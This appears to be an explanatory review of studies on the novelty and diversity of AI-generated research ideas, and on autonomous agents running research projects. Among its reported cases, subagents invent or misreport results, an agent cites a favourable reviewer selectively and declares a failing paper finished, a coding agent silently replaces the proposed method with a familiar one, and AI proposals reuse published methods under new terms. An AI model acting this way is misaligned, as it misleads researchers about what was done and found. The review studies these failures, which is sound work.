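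The models had two tasks. In the first, they inferred a paper's hypothesis from a summary of its experiments. This task has a right answer, so the models ought to agree. In the second, they read the full paper and proposed a new hypothesis that went beyond it, which allows many answers. Each model did each task ten times per paper, producing 24,480 hypotheses in total. The table gives the average cosine similarity (1 minus the cosine distance) between the new hypotheses. Higher numbers mean closer agreement.

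| Pairs of new hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Same paper, different models from one company | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Same paper, different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Hypotheses from different companies' models were nearly as similar as repeated answers from one model. They were less similar than responses to the task with a right answer, where the similarity between different companies' models was 0.77 in materials science and 0.81 in biology.

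Bisht and colleagues also estimated how many distinct hypotheses a set of ten contains, using a score that counts near-duplicates as less than one each. Ten answers from one model to one materials-science prompt amounted to 2.9 distinct hypotheses. Taking one answer from each of ten models raised this only to 3.6, whereas ten hypotheses about ten different papers amounted to 6.5. In biology, the corresponding figures were 2.6, 3.1 and 7.4.

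So asking more models adds only a little variety. But the experiment had no human comparison. Each model had to base its hypothesis on a gap or open question identified in the paper, and many papers list their open questions near the end. Ten biologists given the same paper and instruction might also converge on two or three ideas.

### How much do these differences mean?

Tang and Yang's gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, since with so many ideas even a tiny difference is statistically clear, but it is harder to tell whether they matter. If we picture embeddings as arrows, the breadth figures correspond to angles of about 63.5° for AI ideas and 66.4° for human papers, and the distances from the seed papers to 47.3° and 53.8°. Nobody has shown how many missed discoveries a few degrees represent, and Bao and colleagues found that embedding distance did not predict which of two hypotheses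 a scientist would consider more novel.

Average distance from the seed papers varied more between AI frameworks than between AI and human work. It ranged from 0.265 for the simplest framework to 0.382 for Agent Laboratory, a spread of 0.117, while the overall gap between AI and human work was 0.088. Agent Laboratory came close to the human figure of 0.410, but this may be partly because its prompt asks for details of machine-learning models and datasets even when the subject is medicine or sociology. Adding machine learning to every idea would move the ideas away from their seed papers and towards each other, and Agent Laboratory's ideas were indeed the least varied of the five frameworks.

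The breadth comparison is also biased against the AI systems. It uses the seed papers themselves as the human ideas, and an idea that draws on five papers will usually fall somewhere between them. A set of such blends would be less varied than the original papers even if people had written the blends.

The citation score is the weakest of the four measures. When Tang and Yang tested it on human papers, its correlation with actual citations was 0.155, so it explains about 2% of the differences in citation rank. The overall AI score of 0.387 is also lower than the score for any single framework (0.411 to 0.427), which would be impossible if it were an ordinary average of them. In the separate framework scores, the AI ideas are 13% to 16% below the human papers, less than the 21% that Tang and Yang report.

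The distance comparison has its own weakness, because a human paper qualified by citing just one of the five seeds, even in passing. Chen and colleagues instead started with a human paper and worked back to the earlier papers that had shaped it. The human ideas were more evenly related to these earlier papers than the ideas of the two models tested, and they scored higher on a measure that also rewards closeness to the centre. This method is biased towards making human ideas look close to earlier work, because the earlier papers were selected for their connection to the human idea. Together, the two studies suggest that the distance between human work and its starting point depends largely on how researchers define the starting point.

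The evidence that AI ideas lack variety is stronger. In Chen and colleagues' data, two models built by different companies produced ideas that were more similar to each other than to the human idea. For the same set of papers, ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a similarity of 0.83, while the human idea had a similarity of 0.72 to Qwen's and 0.78 to DeepSeek's.

### Is one idea a fair match for a finished paper?

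Chen and colleagues compared a single attempt by each model with published papers. A fairer test would let the models search, revise and produce many candidate ideas.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, came closer to this. They collected the literature of four computing fields up to the end of 2025 and had agents search it and write proposals, with 20 steps for each. They compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with the papers that researchers in those fields published in 2026.

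For each 2026 paper, a language model checked whether any of the most similar AI proposals shared the paper's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach or research plan. Rarer matches counted for more. Zhong and colleagues scored the human papers against one another in the same way and found overlaps of only 11% to 14%, depending on the field. The AI proposals' overlap with the human papers averaged 18% of that human level.

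When Zhong and colleagues increased the number of proposals up to 17-fold, the overlap rose gently and then levelled off far below the human figure. A shortage of attempts is therefore unlikely to explain why models miss what people go on to do. Human authors had an advantage because they could read work that appeared during 2026, so Zhong and colleagues treat the human level as a reference line.

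The starting instructions affected variety much more. In machine-learning systems, proposals from the model K2 Horizon scored 49% for diversity when every agent received the same general brief and 83% when each received its own topic. The human papers scored 85%. Some of the similarity among AI ideas evidently comes from asking the same question many times.

A proposal that matches no 2026 paper could be either too incremental or too unusual. Zhong and colleagues compared proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older literature in one field, automated research. New human papers had an overlap of 10.3% with earlier work, while the AI proposals had between 4.2% and 6.3%. By this measure, the AI proposals were further from existing research than the human papers. Part of the reason is that research groups often continue their own earlier projects, which raises the human figure. Reviewers who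 didn't know the source also rated the unmatched AI proposals less likely to succeed, giving them 47 out of 100, compared with 72 for unmatched human papers.

This result and Tang and Yang's could both be true of the same ideas, though they seem to conflict. A proposal that combines four known techniques may match no earlier paper, because nobody has combined those four before, and still be close to the papers that introduced them. Zhong and colleagues' labels for DeepSeek's proposals fit this explanation. When the agents had assigned topics and could read each other's work, the average proposal contained 10.4 task-method pairings, twice as many as the average human paper. The agents used most of the tasks and methods that people used, but their pairings covered only about half of the human ones.

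On this reading, AI ideas are usually new in Boden's combinational sense, but incremental because they keep the questions and assumptions of the work they combine. The evidence concerns what models usually propose and comes mostly from small or mid-priced models. None of these studies tested the most capable models of late 2026. GPT-5.4's results give no reason to assume that stronger models will propose less incremental ideas, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came closer to the human mix of ideas than the smaller models did, so ideas could become either more or less incremental as models improve.

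### Research that uses AI tools

A much larger study is often cited as further evidence that AI narrows science, though scientists chose the topics of the research it measured. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026, analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI. These papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the others, and later papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other. Most of the AI papers used tools that propose no hypotheses, such as image classifiers and older statistical methods. Hao and colleagues think the most likely cause of the narrowing is that scientists apply AI where data are plentiful. That can narrow a field even if no language model suggests an idea. They could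 not establish that AI caused the narrowing, and their results for the years since ChatGPT are preliminary.

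## How do scientists rate AI-generated ideas, and what happens when they are tried?

The finding that AI ideas vary less than published papers seems to conflict with an earlier result. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, reported that experts rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of other experts. The same team later had researchers carry out some of the ideas, and the AI ideas were no longer rated higher than the experts' ideas.

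### A blind comparison

Si, Yang and Hashimoto work at Stanford on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with language. They limited the study to new ways of prompting language models, because one person can test such an idea within a few months with little computing power. The ideas covered seven topics, including social bias, computer code and false statements.

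Forty-nine researchers each picked a topic and had ten days to write one idea. They spent 5.5 hours on it on average. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in four steps:

1. The model searched for papers on the topic and ranked them.
2. It wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic. Each prompt contained ten of the papers and the titles of the earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them.
3. A program used embeddings to remove near-duplicates, and the model expanded the remaining ideas into full proposals.
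4. The model compared the proposals in pairs over five rounds, and those with the most wins entered the study.

One of the researchers also picked a set of AI ideas by hand from the same pool. All the proposals followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in one style. In a small check, experts did no better than chance at telling the AI ideas from the human ones. Then 79 reviewers, who did not know the source of any idea, wrote 298 reviews. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

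| Score | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the model | AI ideas, picked by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Both sets of AI ideas scored higher on novelty, whether the researchers averaged the scores by review, by idea or by reviewer. The differences in feasibility could be due to chance.

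The reviewers described several of the human ideas as small changes to existing techniques, or as known techniques applied to a new problem. They praised the AI ideas for originality but criticised them for vague steps, unsuitable datasets and unrealistic demands on computing power or staff.

However, the study compared fairly typical human ideas with AI ideas that had won a tournament against many others. Of the 49 human writers, 37 came up with an idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The ratings were also noisy. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers in half, the two halves agreed on whether an idea belonged in the top or bottom quarter only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

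The same study contains some of the earliest evidence that AI ideas lack variety. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas per topic were distinct. The share of new ideas in each batch kept falling as the model wrote more, even though the prompt listed the titles it had already used. The number of distinct ideas eventually levelled off.

### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

A proposal can sound original because nobody has yet worked out what it involves. To test ideas in practice, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (*The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each one an idea from a topic they knew. AI had generated 24 of the ideas and people had written the other 19, but the researchers did not know which kind they had. Each researcher had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. They could change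 details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight new reviewers then judged the papers and code blind.

| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

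Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, erasing the AI ideas' advantage. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores on each measure, but with only 43 projects, those final gaps could be due to chance.

Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if it brought significant improvements. Afterwards they could see, for example, that a multi-step method for making a model more empathetic did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed that some methods had not been compared with strong rivals, needed a lot of computing power or might not work in other settings. They had almost entirely overlooked these problems when they read the proposals.

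Some of the early enthusiasm for the AI ideas was for plans that were too expensive to carry out. Six of the AI ideas, and none of the human ones, called for people to evaluate the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead. One of these proposals had excited a reviewer because native speakers of several languages would judge a model's answers. In the finished project a language model judged them, and a reviewer objected that this made the improvement hard to believe. When Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, ratings of the remaining AI ideas still fell significantly more than ratings of the human ones.

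The fall in the novelty score is less obvious, since a method can be new whether or not it works. Reviewers may see more clearly what a method does when it has been coded and written up in a finished paper. The score fell by about one point, which roughly equals the AI ideas' original lead in novelty, so the first reviewers may have been responding partly to how the proposals sounded.

Both experiments tested a model from 2024 on one kind of computer science research. A stronger model might write proposals that hold up better, and ideas in other fields might fail for different reasons.

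### Ideas that someone had already published

Some of the AI proposals may have seemed original because reviewers did not recognise their source. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents contained copied ideas and to search for the originals. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents, all new proposals, with a cheaper version of the Stanford team's system. The rest were four of that team's published examples and ten papers by the original AI Scientist.

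The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that every part of the proposed method matched a part of one or two earlier papers, and a 4 meant that much of it came from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers whose papers the experts had named. These researchers confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 documents, or 24%. For six more documents, Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the suspected sources' authors. Including these six raises the share to 36%.

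One confirmed case was an AI proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a method for estimating how sure a language model is of its answers. It matched a 2023 paper step by step but used different terms, such as "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". The Stanford reviewers had given it an overall score of 6, well above the AI average of 4.85.

To catch copying, the Stanford system searched an academic database for papers similar to each proposal, and the model compared the proposal with the ten closest. This check removed only about 1% of proposals. To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. The table shows how often two models recognised the copies.

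| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a literature search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models usually recognised a copy when they had both texts. Finding the source was harder because new terminology can hide it: a search for "resonance graph" may not find a paper about adjacency matrices. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar caught none of the 36 disguised papers that Gupta and Pruthi tested them on.

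Experts who expect copying may see it too readily. In four cases a source's authors lowered the score by at least two points, and the confirmed figures account for this. A more serious gap is that nobody searched human proposals in the same way. Many human ideas also combine two or three earlier methods, and some unknowingly repeat published work, so it is unclear how much worse the AI proposals were. Even expecting copying, the experts gave 16 of the 50 documents a score of 1 or 2, meaning that they considered them mostly or completely original.

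### Hypotheses about scientists' own puzzles

Bao and colleagues extended the question beyond computer science with a survey of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted the hypotheses from each paper and, separately, the puzzle that the paper addressed, with some background. Then 26 models from eight providers, dating from 2025 or earlier, saw only the puzzle and background and proposed as many hypotheses as the paper had.

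The study team invited 112,101 of the authors. About 6% of them, 6,749 scientists, took part, and 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Each author received five AI hypotheses for their own puzzle, selected to differ from one another. They rated each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to pursue it. Participants resembled the other invited scientists in age, citations, number of publications and previous work involving AI, although people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to reply.

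Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, produced more varied hypotheses than models that answered directly. Bao and colleagues measured this by subtracting the embedding of each puzzle from the embedding of the hypothesis proposed for it, then comparing how widely the resulting vectors spread. On one measure, the spread was 0.15 for reasoning models and 0.09 for the others. The reasoning models' spread did not differ significantly from that of the human authors.

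This need not contradict the evidence that AI ideas are less varied than human ones, because the task was different. The models and the authors answered the same question, so the comparison leaves out the choice of question, which is where AI ideas looked most conservative in Tang and Yang's study. Each model also answered each puzzle only once. A model could propose very different things for different puzzles and still repeat itself when asked about the same puzzle ten times, as the models tested by Bisht and colleagues did.

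### The missing null hypotheses

Reasoning did not help with another kind of variety, the use of null hypotheses, which predict that an effect or relationship is absent. Most studies use a null hypothesis as a formal point of comparison, but Bao and colleagues counted only those that a researcher expected to be true. For example, "Stress has no effect on whether ulcers return" would count if it were the paper's main prediction.

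Predictions of no effect are rare even among people, appearing in about 1.0% of a sample of 10,000 papers. The highest rate for any model tested on the sample was 0.33%, for the small model Llama 3.1 8B, and OpenAI's reasoning models o1, o3 and o4-mini had rates of 0.01% or 0.02%. When the human authors had predicted no effect, at least one model did too in only 9.4% of cases.

One puzzle was how the political mix of people's social media feeds over six months affects their feelings about the opposing party. The human authors predicted no effect, reasoning that such hostility is rooted in stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that seeing more opposing views would reduce hostility, while o3 predicted that it would reduce hostility among weak partisans and increase it among strong ones. The o3 prediction is more elaborate, but both models assumed the feed would have an effect.

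A model can propose a null hypothesis, which predicts no effect, although the low rates are evidence that models rarely do. For a puzzle about conflicting reports on gut bacteria and the lifespan of fruit flies, Gemma 3 12B proposed that the bacteria make no difference once the flies absorb the same nutrients.

Two features of the comparison may exaggerate the gap. Models were prompted for "publishable" and "novel" hypotheses, and null results are hard to publish. The human authors may also have known their results, at least preliminary ones, before writing their hypotheses. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that authors had information no model could have. But they found that the gap remained when models received the paper's whole introduction, with sentences that revealed the hypothesis removed, and when a system could search the web.

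The absence of null hypotheses matters because a field that tests only expected effects can miss the fact that some of them do not exist. Bao and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simulation in which AI makes research faster but also makes errors more alike. If the errors of any two studies have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* studies carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

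independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, thirty studies are worth about 23 independent studies. With a correlation of 0.20, they are worth about 4.4, and even a million would be worth only five. In the simulation, AI also hides more null results, which makes small effects look larger than they are, and further studies do not correct this. These numbers are assumptions chosen to illustrate the argument, not estimates of what AI has done to any field.

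### Which hypotheses would scientists pursue?

Scientists' own preferences may narrow the choice further. Besides favouring probable hypotheses over novel ones, they preferred hypotheses like their own. When a hypothesis's cosine similarity to a scientist's own was 0.1 higher, willingness to pursue it was 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale, about the same difference as for one extra point for novelty on the nine-point scale. Scientists rated hypotheses like their own as more feasible and more probable but less novel, and the preference remained after Bao and colleagues allowed for those ratings.

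Senior scientists were somewhat less willing than junior scientists to pursue any AI hypothesis, although both groups rated the hypotheses about equally highly. Everyone knew that AI had written them, so the senior scientists may have been reluctant more because the ideas came from AI than because they thought the ideas were poor.

Social scientists gave the hypotheses the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, and were the least willing to pursue them. Medical researchers were the most willing, but the difference was only 0.23 points after adjusting for the ratings. This difference came mainly from senior scientists, and the fields did not differ significantly among junior scientists. Biologists and medical researchers also gave more weight to probability than social scientists did.

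Bao and colleagues suspect that the social science hypotheses received low ratings because the social sciences have many rival theories, and a hypothesis that makes sense within one theory may look weak to a scientist who favours another. Fields may also use the rating scale differently. A shortage of social science in the training data is an unlikely explanation, because phrases from the social science puzzles appeared more often in a large sample of typical training text than phrases from the biology or chemistry puzzles.

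### Signs of change in the literature

To look for similar patterns in published research, Bao and colleagues analysed 38.9 million papers in medicine and the social sciences from 2010 to 2025. Over the whole period, 74% of medical papers and 77% of social science papers had abstracts with no null statement of any kind. The share had been falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and then it rose in both fields, more sharply in medicine.

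Research topics shifted too. Bao and colleagues represented every paper as an embedding and tracked the centre of each field and the average distance of papers from it. After 2022, the centres of both fields moved away from their 2010 positions more quickly. In medicine, the average distance from the centre grew briefly and then shrank.

The timing is consistent with AI encouraging positive and more concentrated research, but the analysis cannot show that AI was responsible because it does not identify which researchers used a language model. The COVID-19 emergency, which had changed what medical researchers studied, also ended in these years. A null statement in an abstract may report a result rather than a hypothesis, and larger datasets produce fewer null results whether a person or an AI chose the question. To test whether AI editing might be deleting null statements, Bao and colleagues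 had Claude Opus 5.5 polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019, and the share of null statements did not change.

### How can novel ideas form a narrow set?

Reviewers judge one idea at a time. In the Stanford comparison, each reviewer saw about four ideas, and a program had already removed near-duplicates, so the ratings could not reflect how repetitive the model was. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the overall mix of ideas. If a hundred doctors each asked a model for a new approach to ulcers and all received the same unusual proposal, each might reasonably call it novel, even though medicine would have gained only one idea.

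The studies also compared AI ideas with different kinds of human ideas. The Stanford reviewers compared them with ideas that researchers spent an average of five and a half hours writing, while the studies that found AI ideas less varied used published papers. Sternlicht and colleagues' expert likewise found the human ideas more novel when they came from highly rated conference papers. AI ideas can be more original than a typical researcher's quick suggestion but less original than the ideas researchers go on to develop and publish.

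Reviewers also had little chance to uncover a disguised source. They spent about half an hour on each review. Although 80 of the 298 reviews linked to earlier papers to explain why an idea wasn't new, this didn't help with sources the reviewer did not know. The high novelty scores are some evidence that models can produce novel ideas, but they probably overstate how often models do so.

A model that proposed a wide range of ideas would not necessarily widen research. Scientists may choose the most probable and familiar suggestions and leave the unusual ones untested, which Bao and colleagues suggest could explain why the literature is narrowing even though reasoning models produce varied output.

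## What do AI agents do when they must run an open-ended project?

In the Stanford study that tested ideas in practice, people carried out the experiments and had to keep to the proposed methods. An agent that runs a whole project can choose which idea to test first, how thoroughly to test it and what to do when the result disappoints. Any of these decisions can turn an ambitious project into a cautious one.

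The most detailed record of such decisions comes from the shadow evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026. Agents worked on the questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the agents' work. The team spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs, according to its newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The logs show when each agent dropped an idea and on what evidence.

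### Two questions from unpublished papers

The human authors had submitted both papers to the 2026 NeurIPS conference. One paper was about personas, a language model's stable patterns of behaviour. Its authors wanted to know whether they could split a persona into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits were independent, and a test of whether they affected some behaviour that the agent had not trained directly.

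The other paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical or financial records. These models receive some labelled rows as examples and predict the rest without further training. Their accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that would detect harmful changes in the data, ignore harmless ones, and exploit something specific to this type of model.

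The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, so the agents had to choose their own hypotheses.

Both agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for model use, rented graphics processors and access to the web. The agents could pass work to subagents, which started without the main agent's history. One subagent reviewed drafts and saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

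In pilot runs, the agents settled on an approach too soon. Kirgis and colleagues therefore barred the agents in the main runs from writing their papers for the first 48 hours, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough.

### How one agent gave up its main aim

The agent on the personas project planned 42 hours of exploration to compare three methods. The exploration lasted five hours, during which the agent tried one method, saw some basic positive results and ignored the other two.

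The agent's most ambitious claim was that traits trained into a model would carry over to behaviour outside the training. Showing this was its main aim, but it gave up within the first ten hours, after an early test gave a small negative result. It had also relied on little evidence earlier, when it stopped comparing methods after a small positive result.

The agent then used its computing power to repeat the negative finding on models of several sizes from two families. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the paper, thought the effect was missing largely because of the training data. The agent had used small collections of text that it wrote itself or generated with a model, and the harmful behaviours it was looking for are hard to produce even under good conditions. Repeating the test on more models would not reveal a fault in the training texts.

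The AI reviewer first scored the draft 3 out of 10, and the agent ran the stronger experiments it requested. One compared the agent's method, which changes a model's weights, with activation steering, which changes the model's internal signals while it runs. With the same training budget, the agent's method did no better, so the paper's main claim no longer held. The agent declared the paper finished even though its own reviewer still rated it below the standard for acceptance. During the extension, the agent tried one new method in a nine-hour test, which failed, and then stopped, having spent just over a third of its $3,000 budget.

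In a progress report, Africa wrote that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". He did find one negative result interesting. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training on the style of such answers alone did not have this effect.

### From building an alarm to arguing that none could work

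The agent on the alarm project considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then stopped trying to build an alarm from the model's internal signals and instead wrote a paper arguing that such signals could not help. It kept to this plan for the rest of the run, through ten rounds of AI review that each returned a "Weak Reject", and finished with 59% of its budget unspent.

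The agent was probably right to reject the signals it tried. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the paper, wrote that in his experience they don't work. But he objected to the paper's conclusion, because the failure of a few signals doesn't show that no signal could work. The agent's evidence against each hypothesis may have been good enough in this run, unlike in the personas run, where it dropped a hypothesis on weak evidence, but it gave up looking for another hypothesis.

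The paper also offered a substitute, an alarm based only on the model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 when the agent altered the data artificially and 0.60 when the changes were real. Nguyen thought the substitute either repeated one published method or was part of another.

### The grades

Africa and Nguyen used the conference's own review form.

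| Score | Personas paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

An overall score of 2 means "Reject" and 1 "Strong Reject". The personas paper's highest score was for originality. Africa considered its approach new but built mainly on earlier work. Nguyen thought the alarm paper did little more than apply established methods to additional datasets.

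The agents did much better at engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Humans helped only with logistics and a bug in the scaffold, and asked for the final text to be made more readable. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their co-authors for predictions. Nine expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix, but none did.

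The logs contained no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. Subagents did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent caught it each time.

This honesty may have made the final papers less ambitious. The agents tested their boldest hypotheses first, with experiments too small to detect a real effect reliably. An agent that works this way and reports each failure faithfully will discard its boldest ideas first and end up with its least ambitious ones. An agent willing to exaggerate could have kept the bold claim, but its paper would have been worse science.

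### Did the agents fail at invention or at pursuit?

Both graders said the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches. The runs are therefore clearer evidence that agents fail to pursue ambitious ideas than that they cannot think of them. The hypotheses may still not have been novel, since an expert's first ideas may be ones that most people in the field would try. Pursuing an idea also takes some invention, because when the first attempt fails, a researcher needs a better experiment or a second idea, and the agents rarely produced either.

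The agents received AI reviews that identified many of the faults Africa and Nguyen later found, including the hand-picked traits and the general claim based on a few failed signals. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviews mixed serious faults with minor ones, and the agents treated both as similarly important. One lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this verdict in their final reports.

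*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a similar pattern in projects where the agent chose its own question. An AI critic raised 21 to 26 points in each run, and the agent adopted most of them. In every run, the criticism changed how the agent measured or compared things, but it never led the agent to a different question. Some changes were substantial. In one project, the agent stopped measuring how smoothly a set of embeddings changed over time and counted false alarms and missed events instead. Keeping the question may have been the right choice, so this is weaker evidence of a fault than the two rejected papers.

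The co-authors of the shadow evaluations disagree about the underlying cause. Some attribute the failures to a lack of creativity and others to poor judgement or reasoning. A third group blames epistemic lock-in, meaning that an agent becomes committed to an early conclusion and cannot make good use of later feedback. The logs give each view some support:

- The agents did not find new ways to frame the question after their first hypotheses failed, which suggests a lack of creativity.
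- They treated results from small or artificial datasets as decisive, which looks like poor judgement.
- They could have given the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely used subagents to start again. This fits lock-in.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a new agent the same question and a list of the failed experiments, but not the draft paper. If the agent found a promising approach, lock-in would be a better explanation than a general lack of creativity.

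### How far can two papers be trusted?

The evidence comes from five runs on the same two questions: two pilots, the two main runs and a repeat with another model. Similar failures appeared in all five, which shows that capable agents can fail this way. The runs give little indication of how often agents do so or whether they would in other fields.

The grading was not blind, and Africa wrote in a side comment, which he said he would leave out of a real review, that the agent's paper missed the point of his own. Critics would expect this kind of bias, but the AI reviewers had no competing paper to defend and made many of the same criticisms. Some faults were also indisputable. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection without review. Kirgis and colleagues released the material from the runs so that other experts could judge it, but at first they had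 to withhold the detailed logs and the agent's paper for one project because the human paper was still unpublished.

The team's views could have influenced the design and the reading of the logs. Some of its core members are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves in a runaway process, and one of them, Stephan Rabanser, also co-wrote the human paper on alarms. The team disclosed this and recruited collaborators with different expectations. The twelve co-authors who made predictions gave a median 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, and a 60% chance of a more modest success, such as impressing the reviewer without producing an acceptable paper. The results were not far from what this wider group expected. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that Arvind Narayanan, a core member, is "very open" to the possibility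 that these limits will shift quickly.

A reader of AI as Normal Technology raised a different objection, that the test measured a model together with its scaffold, and that tasks such as budgeting time or deciding when to stop exploring may depend heavily on the scaffold. A bug in OpenClaw also forced the team to reset the agent's session 14 times in the alarm run and five times in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the run with far more resets did not produce a noticeably worse paper, but two runs on different questions are weak evidence. After the pilots, the team asked a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold. It made sweeping changes that gave too much weight to a single example, and none seemed to address the main problems.

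The instructions may have encouraged the agents to fall back on negative findings. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed to answer the question, so an agent with no positive result had good reason to write up a negative one.

The study also did not test human researchers under the same conditions. The original authors spent months on their papers and used far more computing power. Human researchers with six days might also drop their most ambitious aim on the first day, though they would probably not stop with most of the budget unspent.

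### A repeat with another model

To find out whether OpenClaw or Claude was responsible, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its own models. They used the "ultra" setting, in which several agents work together. Whenever the agent stopped early, a separate copy of the model reviewed the draft, and the agent then had to continue.

This agent also ran experiments that were too small, reported a negative finding and made no novel contribution. It did improve on the earlier run by finding a dataset in which the change was real.

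It used its time in almost the opposite way to the Claude agents. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. For most of that time it tried different hypotheses, and it began to test one at a larger scale only after it had used most of the money. The team fairly counts this as another failure to manage resources, but the agent did not stop exploring too early. The repeat therefore supports the finding that agents struggle to turn hypotheses into strong research, but gives less support to the narrower finding that they abandon exploration within hours. That behaviour may depend on the model or the scaffold.

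The team planned further runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, although Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still called the two rejected papers their "first results" in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), and said they would repeat the evaluations regularly with better models.

Stronger models have come out since. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This suggests high benchmark scores still don't guarantee good professional work, but it doesn't show whether the newer models would keep pursuing an ambitious hypothesis for longer.

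### Replacing a new design with a familiar one

An agent can also abandon an idea without saying so. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning project from idea to paper with as little human help as possible. Agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ideas by combining pairs of published papers, then planned and evaluated the experiments. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and ran the code. The researchers chose the four ideas after consulting the source papers' authors on quality and feasibility.

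Three attempts failed. One was meant to combine a world model, which learns to predict how an environment will change, with a planner that searches through a tree of possible actions. The new element was training the two together. Training was so slow that the program hit a time limit after 1% of the steps. The coding agent then rewrote the program to use a simpler, standard actor-critic method, in which one part of the system chooses actions and another estimates their value. This program no longer tested the original idea, but the agent justified the change as more efficient and closer to current research.

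In another project, an agent ran into an error while reproducing an existing system for comparison. It made a series of simplifications when it should have looked for the cause. The agents also kept returning to older software libraries and standard data formats from their training data, even when their instructions specified something else.

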